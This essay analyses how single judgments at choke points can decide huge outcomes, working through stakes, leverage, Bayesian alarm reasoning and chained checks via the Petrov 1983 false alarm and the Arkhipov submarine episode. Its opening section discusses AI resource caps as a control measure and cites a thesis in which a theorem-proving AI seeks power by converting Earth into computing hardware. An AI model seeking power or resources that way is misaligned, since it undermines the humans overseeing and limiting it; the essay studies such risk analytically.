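# Single judgments at high-stakes choke points, and what they imply for placing AI there

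## Decision points, stakes and resource limits

One common proposal for keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe is to limit its computation, money, energy or network access. But a system with almost no computation, money or energy could still make a judgment that decides something vast, because judgments take few resources to make, whether a person or a machine makes them. The consequences of a judgment depend on who is waiting for it and what they will do with it.

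Popular history has three favourite examples of a person whose single judgment decided a great deal. According to NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of an American missile launch in 1983, sensed that something was off, and may have prevented a nuclear war by reporting a false alarm. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, stopped the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. All That's Interesting's *How Vasili Arkhipov Saved The World From Cold War Nuclear Armageddon* (2018) repeats a 2002 remark that he "saved the world" by doing so. Günter Schabowski, an East German spokesman, gave a mistaken answer at a press conference in November 1989 that sent crowds to the Berlin Wall. The headline of his Los Angeles Times obituary, *Guenter Schabowski dies at 86; spokesman’s blunder hastened collapse of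 Berlin Wall* (2015), reflects the popular verdict.

Each story is more complicated than it sounds. Petrov could not launch anything himself and reported to several layers of command. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, points out that Arkhipov's only known public account of that night leaves out his own part in it. In *The Fall of the Berlin Wall*, the historian Hans-Hermann Hertle traces the opening of the Wall to confusion among East German leaders, media coverage and overwhelmed border guards, and treats the botched announcement as one cause among several.

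Armed forces are bringing AI closer to positions of this kind. Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the American plan for connecting sensors and commanders across all services, relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information. One of its five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the scheme (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). All five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. But the Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, finds no agreed definitions or limits for the AI tools that might assist those humans. It is also uncertain whether every state would keep the promise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)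 cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggests that automation could tempt weaker states that are losing ground. It also grants that delegating such decisions to AI might make them more rational.

### Choke points, stakes and leverage

A choke point is a position that a large outcome must pass through, so one judgment made there can settle it. Some choke points exist by design, as when a country gives one person sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Others form by accident and last an hour, as when a spokesman who has only half read his note faces a room full of reporters. The term refers to the position, regardless of the rank, intelligence or budget of whoever fills it.

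The stakes of a choice are the difference in value between the outcomes that the available options lead to. Since nobody knows for certain where an option will lead, the comparison has to use expected values, that is, averages over the possible outcomes with each outcome weighted by its probability. For two options *a* and *b*, with *V* standing for the value of what happens:

stakes = | E[V | a] − E[V | b] |

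Suppose one answer leaves a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, and the other leaves an 11 percent chance. The expected deaths are 10,000 and 110,000, so the stakes are the difference, 100,000 lives. That is a tenth of the disaster's death toll, because the choice of answer changes the probability of the disaster by 10 percentage points. If both answers left the same chance of disaster, the stakes would be zero, however many people the disaster would kill.

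Stakes in this sense are different from how much an agent can do, though the two are easy to confuse. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades the causal impact of AI agents from "observation only" to "comprehensive", and an agent with a limited suite of actions is graded "minor". The paper suggests empowerment as a possible metric. Empowerment is usually defined as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into the later state of its surroundings. An agent that can answer only yes or no has at most one bit of empowerment, no matter how much depends on its answer. The paper's category of "mediated environment", in which an agent influences the outside world only through human intermediaries, fits choke points better.

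Leverage is the stakes of a choice divided by the resources spent in making it:

leverage = stakes / resources spent

If the judgment in the example costs one cent of computation, its leverage is ten million lives per dollar. A flood barrier that protected the same 100,000 people for a billion dollars would have a leverage of one life per 10,000 dollars. The figure for the judgment excludes the missiles or the army that carry it out. These are very expensive, but other people paid for them beforehand, and a limit on the judge's resources counts only what the judge uses.

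A resource cap is a limit on what an AI system may use or acquire, such as computation, energy, money, time or network access. The case for caps assumes that an AI would do harm by acquiring resources. Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts massive change from advanced AI, mainly because capable agents will tend to seek large amounts of power and resources. Its example is a superintelligent theorem prover that turns the Earth into computing hardware because any additional computing power, time or physical security makes it slightly more likely to settle a conjecture. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, also starts from the premise that an agent with goals needs resources. It argues that whoever controls those resources can influence the agent's choices, and that cutting off its computation ends the agent.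 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein tried a more direct approach in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), limiting the AI's effect on the world instead of its inputs, but their first difficulty was defining a small change.

*How to Count AIs* includes rights, such as a licence to operate machinery or permission to use a trademark, among resources. The authority to have one's answer obeyed would then also be a resource, and removing an AI system from a choke point would count as capping its resources. A narrower sense, covering only what an operator can meter, is more useful because it leaves authority out. If authority were included, caps would limit stakes by definition, so whether they do would not be an open question. Even in the narrower sense, more resources are not always worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) observes that they may be irrelevant to a task or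 may improve verification, monitoring and recovery. It also observes that a restriction in force on the first day is weak evidence about later boundaries, since operators expand a system's role. A cap therefore needs continuing enforcement. A cap limits resources, the denominator of leverage, and affects stakes, the numerator, only where they come from what the system consumes or acquires.

### When a judgment is decisive

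People at choke points make many judgments that turn out not to matter. A judgment is decisive when three conditions hold together.

A decision requires that the person could have judged otherwise and had the means to do so. For a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, the condition instead means that another answer was within the program's range and that a somewhat different input or training run would have produced it. If a program returns "no" to every input, whoever installed it made the real decision.

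For a single judgment to decide the outcome, someone or something further along must have been ready to act on the other choice. This is the doubtful condition in Petrov's case, since a report that his superiors disbelieved would have changed little.

A single judgment is decisive only if nothing later would have led to the same outcome anyway. A later check might have caught an error, or other causes might have produced the same result a week afterwards. The second possibility applies to Schabowski's remark, because the East German government was already under heavy pressure to relax its travel rules. Whether a remark was decisive depends on the period considered, since it can determine what happens on a given night and make little difference to the state of the country a year later.

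All three conditions concern events that did not happen, so they are easy to satisfy with a good story. To guard against this, the political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), recommend the "minimal-rewrite rule", under which historians consider only alternatives that were available, that the people concerned actually weighed, and that narrowly lost. The rule also excludes cases where the supposed cause and its effect are so far apart in time that other things could not plausibly have stayed equal. By this standard, it is fair to ask what would have followed had Petrov confirmed the alarm, but not to credit him with everything that has happened since 1983.

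### When later checks fail too

The third condition is seldom all or nothing. Usually a wrong judgment passes through further checks, each of which may or may not stop it. Call the wrong judgment *W*, and let *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ stand for the failure of the first, second and third check after it. If disaster follows only when every check fails, then:

P(disaster | W) = P(F₁ | W) × P(F₂ | W, F₁) × P(F₃ | W, F₁, F₂)

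The upright bar means "given". Each factor is the chance that a check fails given that everything before it has gone wrong, which is often much higher than the check's usual failure rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that disaster follows only if three later checks all fail. If each check fails one time in ten, whatever happened before, the chance of disaster is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If each fails half the time once the earlier ones have failed, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 8. If the first fails one time in ten and the next two each fail half the time once the earlier ones have failed, the chance is 1 in 40. In that last case, someone who tested each check separately could measure a failure rate of one in ten for all three and underestimate the chance of disaster by a factor of 25. This happens when the checks have a common cause of failure, meaning a shared fault or pressure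 that defeats them together, such as a faulty screen that three officers all read.

The stakes of a judgment also depend on this product, the chance that all the later checks fail. If a disaster would kill ten million people and the right judgment would avoid it altogether, the stakes are 10,000 lives when that chance is 1 in 1,000. The stakes of the same judgment rise to 1.25 million lives when the chance is 1 in 8.

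Engineers use chains like this to estimate the risk of accidents that have not yet happened. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates the method with the crash of a Concorde airliner in July 2000. A tyre burst on runway debris, a fuel tank ruptured as a result, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had crashed before, so the risk could not have been estimated from past Concorde crashes. But Concorde tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on the subsonic fleet, and more than 10 percent of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. An analyst could have estimated the probabilities of the first two links from Concorde's own history and those of the other two from fires on other aircraft. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) also uses four links for a nuclear war arising from a crisis over Cuba: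 an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war.

Human links are much harder to measure than tyres. Hellman concedes that a cooling pump either works or has failed, while crises vary in severity. In a 2008 paper he put the chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear use between 1 and 50 percent, and that fifty-fold range carries through to the final estimate. He suggests about 25 percent for Arkhipov's submarine, if the reports are correct, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use the weapon. He starts from 50 percent for a 1999 dispute at Pristina airport in Kosovo, in which a British general refused an American superior's order because it risked combat with Russian troops. His reason is again that one of the two officers favoured the risky course. The two figures measure slightly different things,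 but both rest on little more than counting the officers on each side. Hellman argues that crude numbers can still separate a yearly risk of one in a hundred million from one in a hundred. That seems right for his purpose, which is to argue about nuclear deterrence as a whole. For a single judgment, the formula is more useful for finding the weak link than for estimating the risk.

### Critical junctures

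In political science, Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a given outcome. The term sounds like "choke point" but means something different. These choices set institutions on a path that is hard to leave. The period can last several years, as long as it is short compared with the process it starts. During it, the usual economic, organisational and ideological constraints loosen, and influential people such as political leaders, officials and judges have an unusually wide range of options. Capoccia (2016), in *Critical junctures*, calls their decisions "causally decisive".

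A choke point is a position that can exist for decades without anything happening there. The constraints around it don't have to loosen, and the person who occupies it may have no influence during the rest of the year. Petrov had a strict procedure and a short list of possible reports, and if his report mattered, it was because other people had fixed duties to perform on receiving it. A choke point can still occur within a critical juncture. Hertle, in *The Fall of the Wall*, calls the night of 9 November 1989 the decisive moment of East Germany's collapse. That autumn was arguably a critical juncture for the East German state, and a press conference was a choke point within it for part of one evening.

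Capoccia and Kelemen also propose a way to score how critical a juncture was. One ingredient is the "probability jump", which compares the probability of the outcome after the juncture with its lowest value just before or during it:

probability jump = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − ln P_after)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the denominator gives more weight to junctures that leave the outcome nearly certain. A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.33, and a last-minute decision that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05, although the second may look more dramatic. The other component, "temporal leverage", is the logarithm of the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome divided by the length of the juncture. It resembles leverage defined as stakes per unit of resource, with time in place of resources. Capoccia and Kelemen do not expect historians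 to calculate such scores, and offer the formula to help people think clearly about competing accounts of the same outcome.

They also insist on naming what a juncture was critical for, since an upheaval in a country's party system may leave its form of government unchanged. Much writing in the field is less precise. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* argues that the literature lacks a theory of causality, so readers can hardly tell what a researcher is claiming by calling an event a critical juncture. The conditions for a decisive judgment are narrower, which has the advantage that a historian can more easily show that one of them fails.

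Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture includes periods when sweeping change was possible and people considered it but rejected it, so a scholar who collects only upheavals ends up with a biased sample. The same holds for choke points. Schabowski is famous because the Wall opened, but Petrov and Arkhipov are famous for a war that didn't happen. To know whether they decided anything, we have to work out what their superiors and shipmates would have done if the two men had given the opposite answer.

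## Judging an alarm: Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in Serpukhov-15, the secret bunker south of Moscow from which the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites. The screens indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the shift, had to decide whether the launches were real, and he told his superiors that they were not.

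The official account was still secret when Petrov described the night to the journalist David Hoffman in The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999). Most of the story comes from that interview and a few later ones, so it depends on Petrov's memory of a few minutes more than fifteen years earlier. The physical cause of the alarm is easier to check, because anyone can calculate where the sun and the satellites were.

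### Why the satellites gave a false alarm

Soviet ground radars could detect an incoming warhead only after it rose above the horizon, which gave leaders as much as 15 minutes to decide what to do. The Oko ("eye") satellites were expected to extend that to perhaps 30 minutes by detecting missiles soon after launch. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain how they worked. Nine satellites on long, narrow orbits took turns covering the American missile fields from about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there the fields lay almost on the edge of the Earth's disc, so a rising missile would show up against black space. The angle also helped to keep out sunlight reflected from clouds and snow, because that light had to cross a great deal of air to reach the satellite, and the sensors probably measured infrared wavelengths that water vapour and carbon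 dioxide absorb. But the same air hid a missile until it had climbed out of the lower atmosphere, which shortened the warning by about a minute.

On the night of the alarm, an unlucky alignment defeated this arrangement. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, with Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, directly between it and the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but around the autumn equinox, high clouds at that shallow angle could act as mirrors and send far more light towards the sensor. They also lay above much of the air that would otherwise have absorbed the light. Forden and colleagues are guessing that the clouds were there, but the guess fits what Petrov and other sources told Hoffman, that the satellite had picked up sunlight from the tops of clouds. It also fits an apparent Soviet decision, a year later, to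 keep another satellite over the Atlantic, which gave a second angle on the same missile fields.

The satellites sent their data to the ground, where a computer compared the signal with the background noise and classified it as a missile launch. As other clouds caught the light, the count rose to five. Petrov said in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system accepted it. The detections and checks were weaker evidence than their numbers suggest, because the five detections had a common cause and any check that used only the light reaching Cosmos 1382 started from the same misleading input. A second satellite at a different angle would have been more useful than another layer of processing.

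### What Petrov saw and reported

A red panel lit up with the word "launch". A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the wording changed to "missile strike". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The Sun Journal reported that 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards Petrov's command post, on a mezzanine above the control room, and that he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

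By then the alarm may already have reached the General Staff, the military body that would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Petrov told Hoffman that a report of a single launch did not usually go straight there, but that several reports in quick succession had set off an automatic alert at the General Staff before he could judge whether they were genuine. Forden and colleagues more cautiously call this possible, since the General Staff seems to have been calling Petrov for more information.

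Petrov told Hoffman that he decided in less than five minutes, with a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on a later book by Hoffman, says he had ten minutes, while Petrov told the BBC that no rule set a time limit. He rang the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right. Some retellings say he kept the alarm to himself, and the BBC's article says at one point that he decided not to report the launches, but it also describes the phone call. If the automatic alert did reach his superiors, they had both the computer's alarm and Petrov's opinion that it was false.

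Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm is the one he gave Hoffman. His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, and "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also knew the system well. Russia Matters describes him as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time adjusting Oko's software and took regular shifts in the bunker to keep up with it. He thought the system had gone into service too early and called it "raw". In 2013 he added that the alert's strength and clarity had made him suspicious, because he doubted that a target could have passed all those checks in the circumstances.

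Petrov also mentioned that the ground radars showed nothing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview, he appears to have trusted them more than the satellites. But the empty radar screens were weak evidence if he decided within five minutes of the first alarm. An American missile needed 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars would have picked it up about 15 minutes before impact, so the screens should have been empty at that point whether or not an attack was under way. The lack of a radar detection became strong evidence only some minutes later, while he was waiting.

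None of this made him certain, and he told both the BBC and the Associated Press that he had put the odds at 50-50. A film about the incident shows him worrying that he might be responsible for a nuclear war, but he said in the later interview that he had no time for such thoughts. He had to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

### What an alarm proves

A warning system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not there, and a miss is a failure to report one that is. How far to trust an alarm depends on how often the system makes these errors, but also on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen at all, before anyone considers the alarm. Bayes' rule combines the three:

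P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

This example uses illustrative figures for a 12-hour shift, the length Petrov worked, because the real figures for Oko are not public. It assumes that the chance of an American attack during a given shift, called the prior, is 1 in 100,000, or about 0.7 percent a year. It also assumes that the system detects 95 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful shift in 1,000, or about once in 16 months. In 100 million shifts there would be 1,000 attacks, of which 950 would set off the alarm, and about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 0.9 percent of alarms would therefore mean a real attack, even though the system is right on 99.9 percent of peaceful shifts, because peaceful shifts are so much more common than attacks.

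If a report of only five missiles is 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack, it lowers the odds of an attack by a factor of 50. The probability then drops to about 0.02 percent, which would make Petrov's decision easy.

But the autumn of 1983 was a bad time to assume a peacetime prior. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks before, and NATO was preparing Able Archer, an exercise that simulated preparations for a nuclear attack. A CIA study of the war scare describes RYAN, an operation in which the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, watched worldwide for signs that the United States was planning a war. In February 1983, Moscow cabled KGB officers abroad that the operation had become especially urgent. Someone who shared these fears might have put the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 100. With the same satellites, the probability that an alarm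 meant an attack would then be about 91 percent, and it would still be 16 percent after accounting for the small number of missiles.

| Evidence | Probability of attack, prior of 1 in 100,000 | Probability of attack, prior of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 0.9% | 91% |
| Alarm showing only five missiles | 0.02% | 16% |
| Alarm showing hundreds of missiles | 32% | 99.8% |

The bottom row assumes that hundreds of reported missiles are 50 times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm. Forden makes the same point without numbers in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, arguing that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake. The reasoning that served Petrov well would then have suggested that the attack was real, even though no missiles had been launched.

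In November 1979, American officers faced an alarm after someone had loaded a training tape of a massive Soviet attack into a live warning computer. The attack looked just as they would have expected, so its size gave them no reason to doubt it. They cancelled the alert after checking the raw satellite data and the radars, neither of which depended on the tape. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced a stranger alarm, showing two missiles, then none, then 200, with different totals at different command posts. Many officers took that alarm less seriously from the start.

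The factor of 50 is also open to question, because it holds only if the Americans would have attacked in the way Petrov's superiors expected. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a single rocket, which turned out to be carrying Norwegian and American instruments for studying the northern lights. Forden and colleagues show that its path also fitted that of a Trident missile fired to blind the radars before a larger attack. If it had been such a missile, the first sign of a full-scale war would have been a single launch.

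A prior of 1 in 100 for one shift is also extremely high. If it had held for every shift in a month, the chance of an attack that month would have been about 45 percent. Frightened people are unlikely to do that calculation, and institutions can build the fear into their procedures. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear strategy and an advocate of disarmament, wrote that NORAD, the American command responsible for missile warning, in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a tense period the intelligence estimate could be one of the two, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence in an attack.

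The same calculation, run backward from Petrov's 50-50, implies that he began the night thinking there was a 5 percent chance of attack, if he gave the alarm and the five missiles the weights assumed here. More likely, he had no such figure in mind and said "50-50" to mean that he did not know.

### When to report an attack as real

Even an exact probability would not have told Petrov what to report. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, C_false the cost of reporting an attack that is not happening, and C_miss the cost of dismissing one that is. Reporting the attack as real has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and dismissing it has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. It is better to report the attack as real when

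(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold for reporting an attack is 50 percent, which is exactly Petrov's estimate. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, he should report an attack only when he is more than 90 percent sure. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a probability of just over 1 percent is enough.

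With the peacetime prior, five missiles on the screen justify reporting an attack only if a miss is more than about 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm. With the war-scare prior, that threshold falls to a little over five times. Two officers with the same screen and training could therefore give opposite reports without either reasoning badly.

Putting values on the two errors is harder than the algebra. If leaders believed a false alarm, they could start a nuclear war, and they could not take back a launch because missiles have no recall or self-destruct mechanism (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016). In a real attack, the American warheads would arrive whatever Petrov said, so the harm from a miss would be lost time, which leaders might have used to reach shelter or to fire missiles they would otherwise lose. A general whose task is to guarantee retaliation would consider losing those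 missiles a disaster, but someone who sees no point in killing millions of Americans once deterrence has failed may think it hardly matters. Engineers can test how well a satellite detects infrared light, but they cannot measure how likely an American president is to order a surprise attack, or what a retaliatory strike is worth.

The expected harm from a false alarm also depends on the chance that every later check fails and war follows. Russia Matters quotes a Stanford professor's estimate of about a hundred million deaths on the first day. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, Petrov's wrong confirmation would have caused 100,000 deaths on average, and with a chance of 1 in 2, 50 million. The radars also limited the harm from a miss, since they would have detected real warheads some minutes after he dismissed them. An officer who trusts his superiors to catch false alarms can reasonably pass on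 quite doubtful warnings. But if his superiors trust him to have checked them already, a doubtful warning can move up the chain while everyone assumes that someone else has examined it.

Petrov told the BBC that protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts. A rule like this fixes in advance the prior probability of an attack and the weight given to each kind of error, probably without anyone having written them down. It also reinforces what Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call automation bias, the risk that people surrender their judgment to a machine in a crisis.

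### Would the Soviet leadership have launched?

Petrov could have confirmed the alarm. He had a direct line to his superiors and thought nobody would have criticized him for it. He was at 50-50, so he must have been close to doing it. He also believed that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have confirmed it. His case therefore meets the first condition for a decisive judgment, that another choice was open, and fits Capoccia and Kelemen's rule that historians should consider only alternatives that narrowly lost.

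Experts disagree about the second condition, that someone would have acted on the other choice. Blair thought Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide. He believed the whole Soviet system, not just Andropov, expected an attack in 1983 and was ready to respond very quickly.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces and one of Forden's co-authors, takes the opposite view. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he says in an interview with Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. He counts at least three layers of command above the satellite centre (the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff) and thinks somebody in them would have recognised the alarm as false. If nobody had, he says, the leadership would at most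 have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, raising the readiness of the command system involved further steps, including the supreme commander's arrival at a command centre to take formal command of the armed forces.

Podvig mainly argues that the Soviet Union had no policy of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. It planned to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survived. During the 1980s it was moving towards a policy of firing while an attack was still in progress, but only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If he is right, the alarm of September 1983 could not have led to a launch, because no warheads were coming.

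Some of the history supports him. Early Soviet ballistic missiles were kept on duty without their nuclear warheads, according to Podvig (2025), and the Union of Concerned Scientists finds that until the early 1970s the country had no warning system that would have let it put missiles on alert. Blair (1993) himself described a Soviet exercise in November 1984 that tested the "dead hand", a system for launching thousands of warheads after an attack had killed the leadership. A government that expected to fire on warning would have had less need for such a system. Yet the project also suggests that Soviet planners worried about losing the ability to retaliate, which is a reason to fire early.

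Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and another expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radars to confirm an attack before launching. Unlike Podvig's account, this implies that satellites and radars together might have been enough, without any explosions. Forden and colleagues report that experts also disagreed about Russian policy in 2000. Russian experts said their doctrine required the detection of a massive attack, while some Western analysts believed a smaller one would be enough. It remains unclear what the Soviet Union would have done about a large alarm that the radars seemed to support. But the 1983 alarm, which showed five missiles and relied on one satellite's data, met neither Podvig's condition nor Dvorkin's.

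The strength of Blair's argument is that it concerns frightened people, who don't always follow doctrine. Hoffman's article cites a former CIA analyst and a study by the agency for the view that Andropov was obsessed with a surprise attack, and no manual shows what he would have done after a phone call in the middle of the night. The argument's weak point is its claim that the leadership would have had only a couple of minutes to decide. Before the satellites came into service, the radars could have given the leadership at most 15 minutes of warning. In September 1983 it could have ignored the satellites, waited for the radars and been no worse off than it had been two years earlier.

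Blair (1997) used the Norwegian rocket of 1995, one of the few famous false alarms, as his evidence that keeping missiles on alert is dangerous. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the message had not reached the right people, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Some Western analysts see this as a possible failure of command, while Russian experts say it proved that their system worked. Either way, the incident is weak evidence about 1983, because the Cold War was over by 1995 and Russia's satellites were correctly showing that no missiles had left the American fields, whereas in Petrov's case the error came from a satellite.

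The timing is evidence against the popular story on the third condition, that nothing later would have led to the same outcome anyway. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm and the General Staff had believed him, the radars should have been able to detect any real warheads within about ten minutes, and they would have found none. For a war to follow, the leadership would have had to fire before then or disregard the radars. Podvig's argument is stronger for this particular alarm, though Blair's view is a reason not to put the risk at zero. Petrov's judgment probably did not prevent a nuclear war, but it may have kept senior officers from spending the next ten minutes treating the alarm as real, perhaps with their forces at higher readiness. That could have been dangerous if the Americans had noticed.

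Nobody has established what happened at the top of the Kremlin that night. Forden and colleagues found it unclear who could have authorised a launch at the time, and Hoffman reports that the "suitcase" meant to let the Soviet leader take part in the decision remotely was still under development. Podvig acknowledges that we do not know what would have followed if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or kept silent. We also do not know whether the officers above him already doubted the alarm before he called. A full log from the bunker might have helped, but Petrov did not keep one that night. He told investigators that this was because he had a phone in one hand and the intercom in the other.

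## Requiring several people to agree: Vasili Arkhipov in 1962

Petrov's superiors could have overruled him. But the Soviet submarine B-59 was out of touch with Moscow during the Cuban Missile Crisis, so only the men on board could stop its captain from firing a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known version, the captain needed two other officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Witnesses disagree about much of this, and it is not clear that any rule required all three to agree.

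B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left Kola Bay in northern Russia for Cuba on 1 October 1962. Each carried 22 torpedoes, including a nuclear one that the American navy did not know about. President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba on 22 October, and the next day Moscow ordered the submarines to take up positions in the Atlantic and keep watch. Valentin Savitsky commanded B-59. Arkhipov, who held the same rank, was on board as chief of staff of the brigade that all four boats belonged to.

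### What the witnesses reported

*Подводники в Карибском кризисе* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis"; M. P. Komarov, 2022) reconstructs the chase from the logs of the American destroyers, which are the best evidence for the times. By 17:33 on 27 October, the destroyers had dropped at least 15 practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. B-59 surfaced after dark, at either 20:24 or about 20:50, depending on the log entry.

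Savitsky may not have known that the explosions were signals. The American government had sent its surfacing procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it (National Security Archive, 2012). Komarov notes that B-59 surfaced on an easterly course, as the procedure required, so either the crew knew about it or the course was a coincidence.

*Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* (Alexander Mozgovoi, 2002) contains the account that made the incident famous. Orlov led the submarine's radio-interception group. The batteries were nearly flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments, and men were fainting from the heat and bad air. After about four hours of this, an explosion stronger than the others shook the boat. Savitsky, who had failed to reach the General Staff, summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear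 torpedo and told him to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. "We will die, but we will sink them all," Orlov remembered him saying. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

Orlov doesn't describe a vote or a refusal, and he gives much of the credit to Savitsky himself. The crisis he describes may also have passed well before B-59 surfaced. If the logs record all the explosions, the last came almost three hours earlier.

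Ryurik Ketov placed the dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. In a 2012 interview with the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, which the National Security Archive summarises, he said that American aircraft and ships startled Savitsky on the conning tower, the raised structure above the hull. Thinking war had begun, Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow way down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov commanded a different submarine, B-4, so he must have heard this from someone else.

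Anatoly Leonenko was in charge of B-59's torpedoes, and Komarov quotes his memoir at length. Before the submarine surfaced, Savitsky sent him to prepare the stern tubes, which held conventional torpedoes for self-defence. The officer there froze, and a petty officer objected that this meant war and that they ought to be at home, where their brides were waiting. Leonenko swore at the men until they obeyed. Once B-59 was on the surface, low-flying aircraft opened fire so loudly that nobody in the control room could hear spoken orders. Savitsky ordered a dive and told the crew to prepare tube 1, which held the nuclear torpedo, and tube 2. A signalman then got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight, which delayed Savitsky. Arkhipov saw a light signal from an American ship and cancelled the dive.

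This largely supports Ketov, but it leaves open whether Savitsky wanted the nuclear weapon or was only preparing the forward tubes. Other versions change the order in which the men went down. The historian Serhii Plokhy, writing in The Spectator, has Savitsky rush below while the signalman gets stuck behind him. Peace News, a British pacifist newspaper, adds in its summary of Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly* that the crew closed the torpedo tube doors afterwards, which would mean the order had got through and the men had started to carry it out.

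Peace News also reports that Orlov, Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov all remembered an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was still submerged. But in the passage from Leonenko's memoir that Komarov quotes, the torpedoes he prepared underwater were conventional. Mikhailov's memoir may not be independent of Orlov's account, since it came out ten years later and describes the flat batteries, the heat and the fainting sailors almost phrase for phrase as Orlov did.

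Arkhipov was the only surviving eyewitness from the conning tower when he spoke at a Moscow conference in 1997. In his talk, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he asked why B-59 did not use its weapons but never mentioned anything he did himself. In his account, an aircraft's searchlights prevented a disaster by accident. The aircraft switched on the powerful lights one to three seconds before it opened fire, and the glare left Savitsky unable to give any order. When Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov thought that without the glare, Savitsky might have instinctively ordered a dive, and once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked where the shots had been aimed.

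Arkhipov's silence about the nuclear order is weak evidence that there was none, because he had reasons to be discreet. According to the National Security Archive, the commanders tried to keep the incident secret for almost 40 years. Their draft report of December 1962, which Arkhipov probably wrote, does not mention it. In the talk, he called the 1995 newspaper article that revealed the story part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces.

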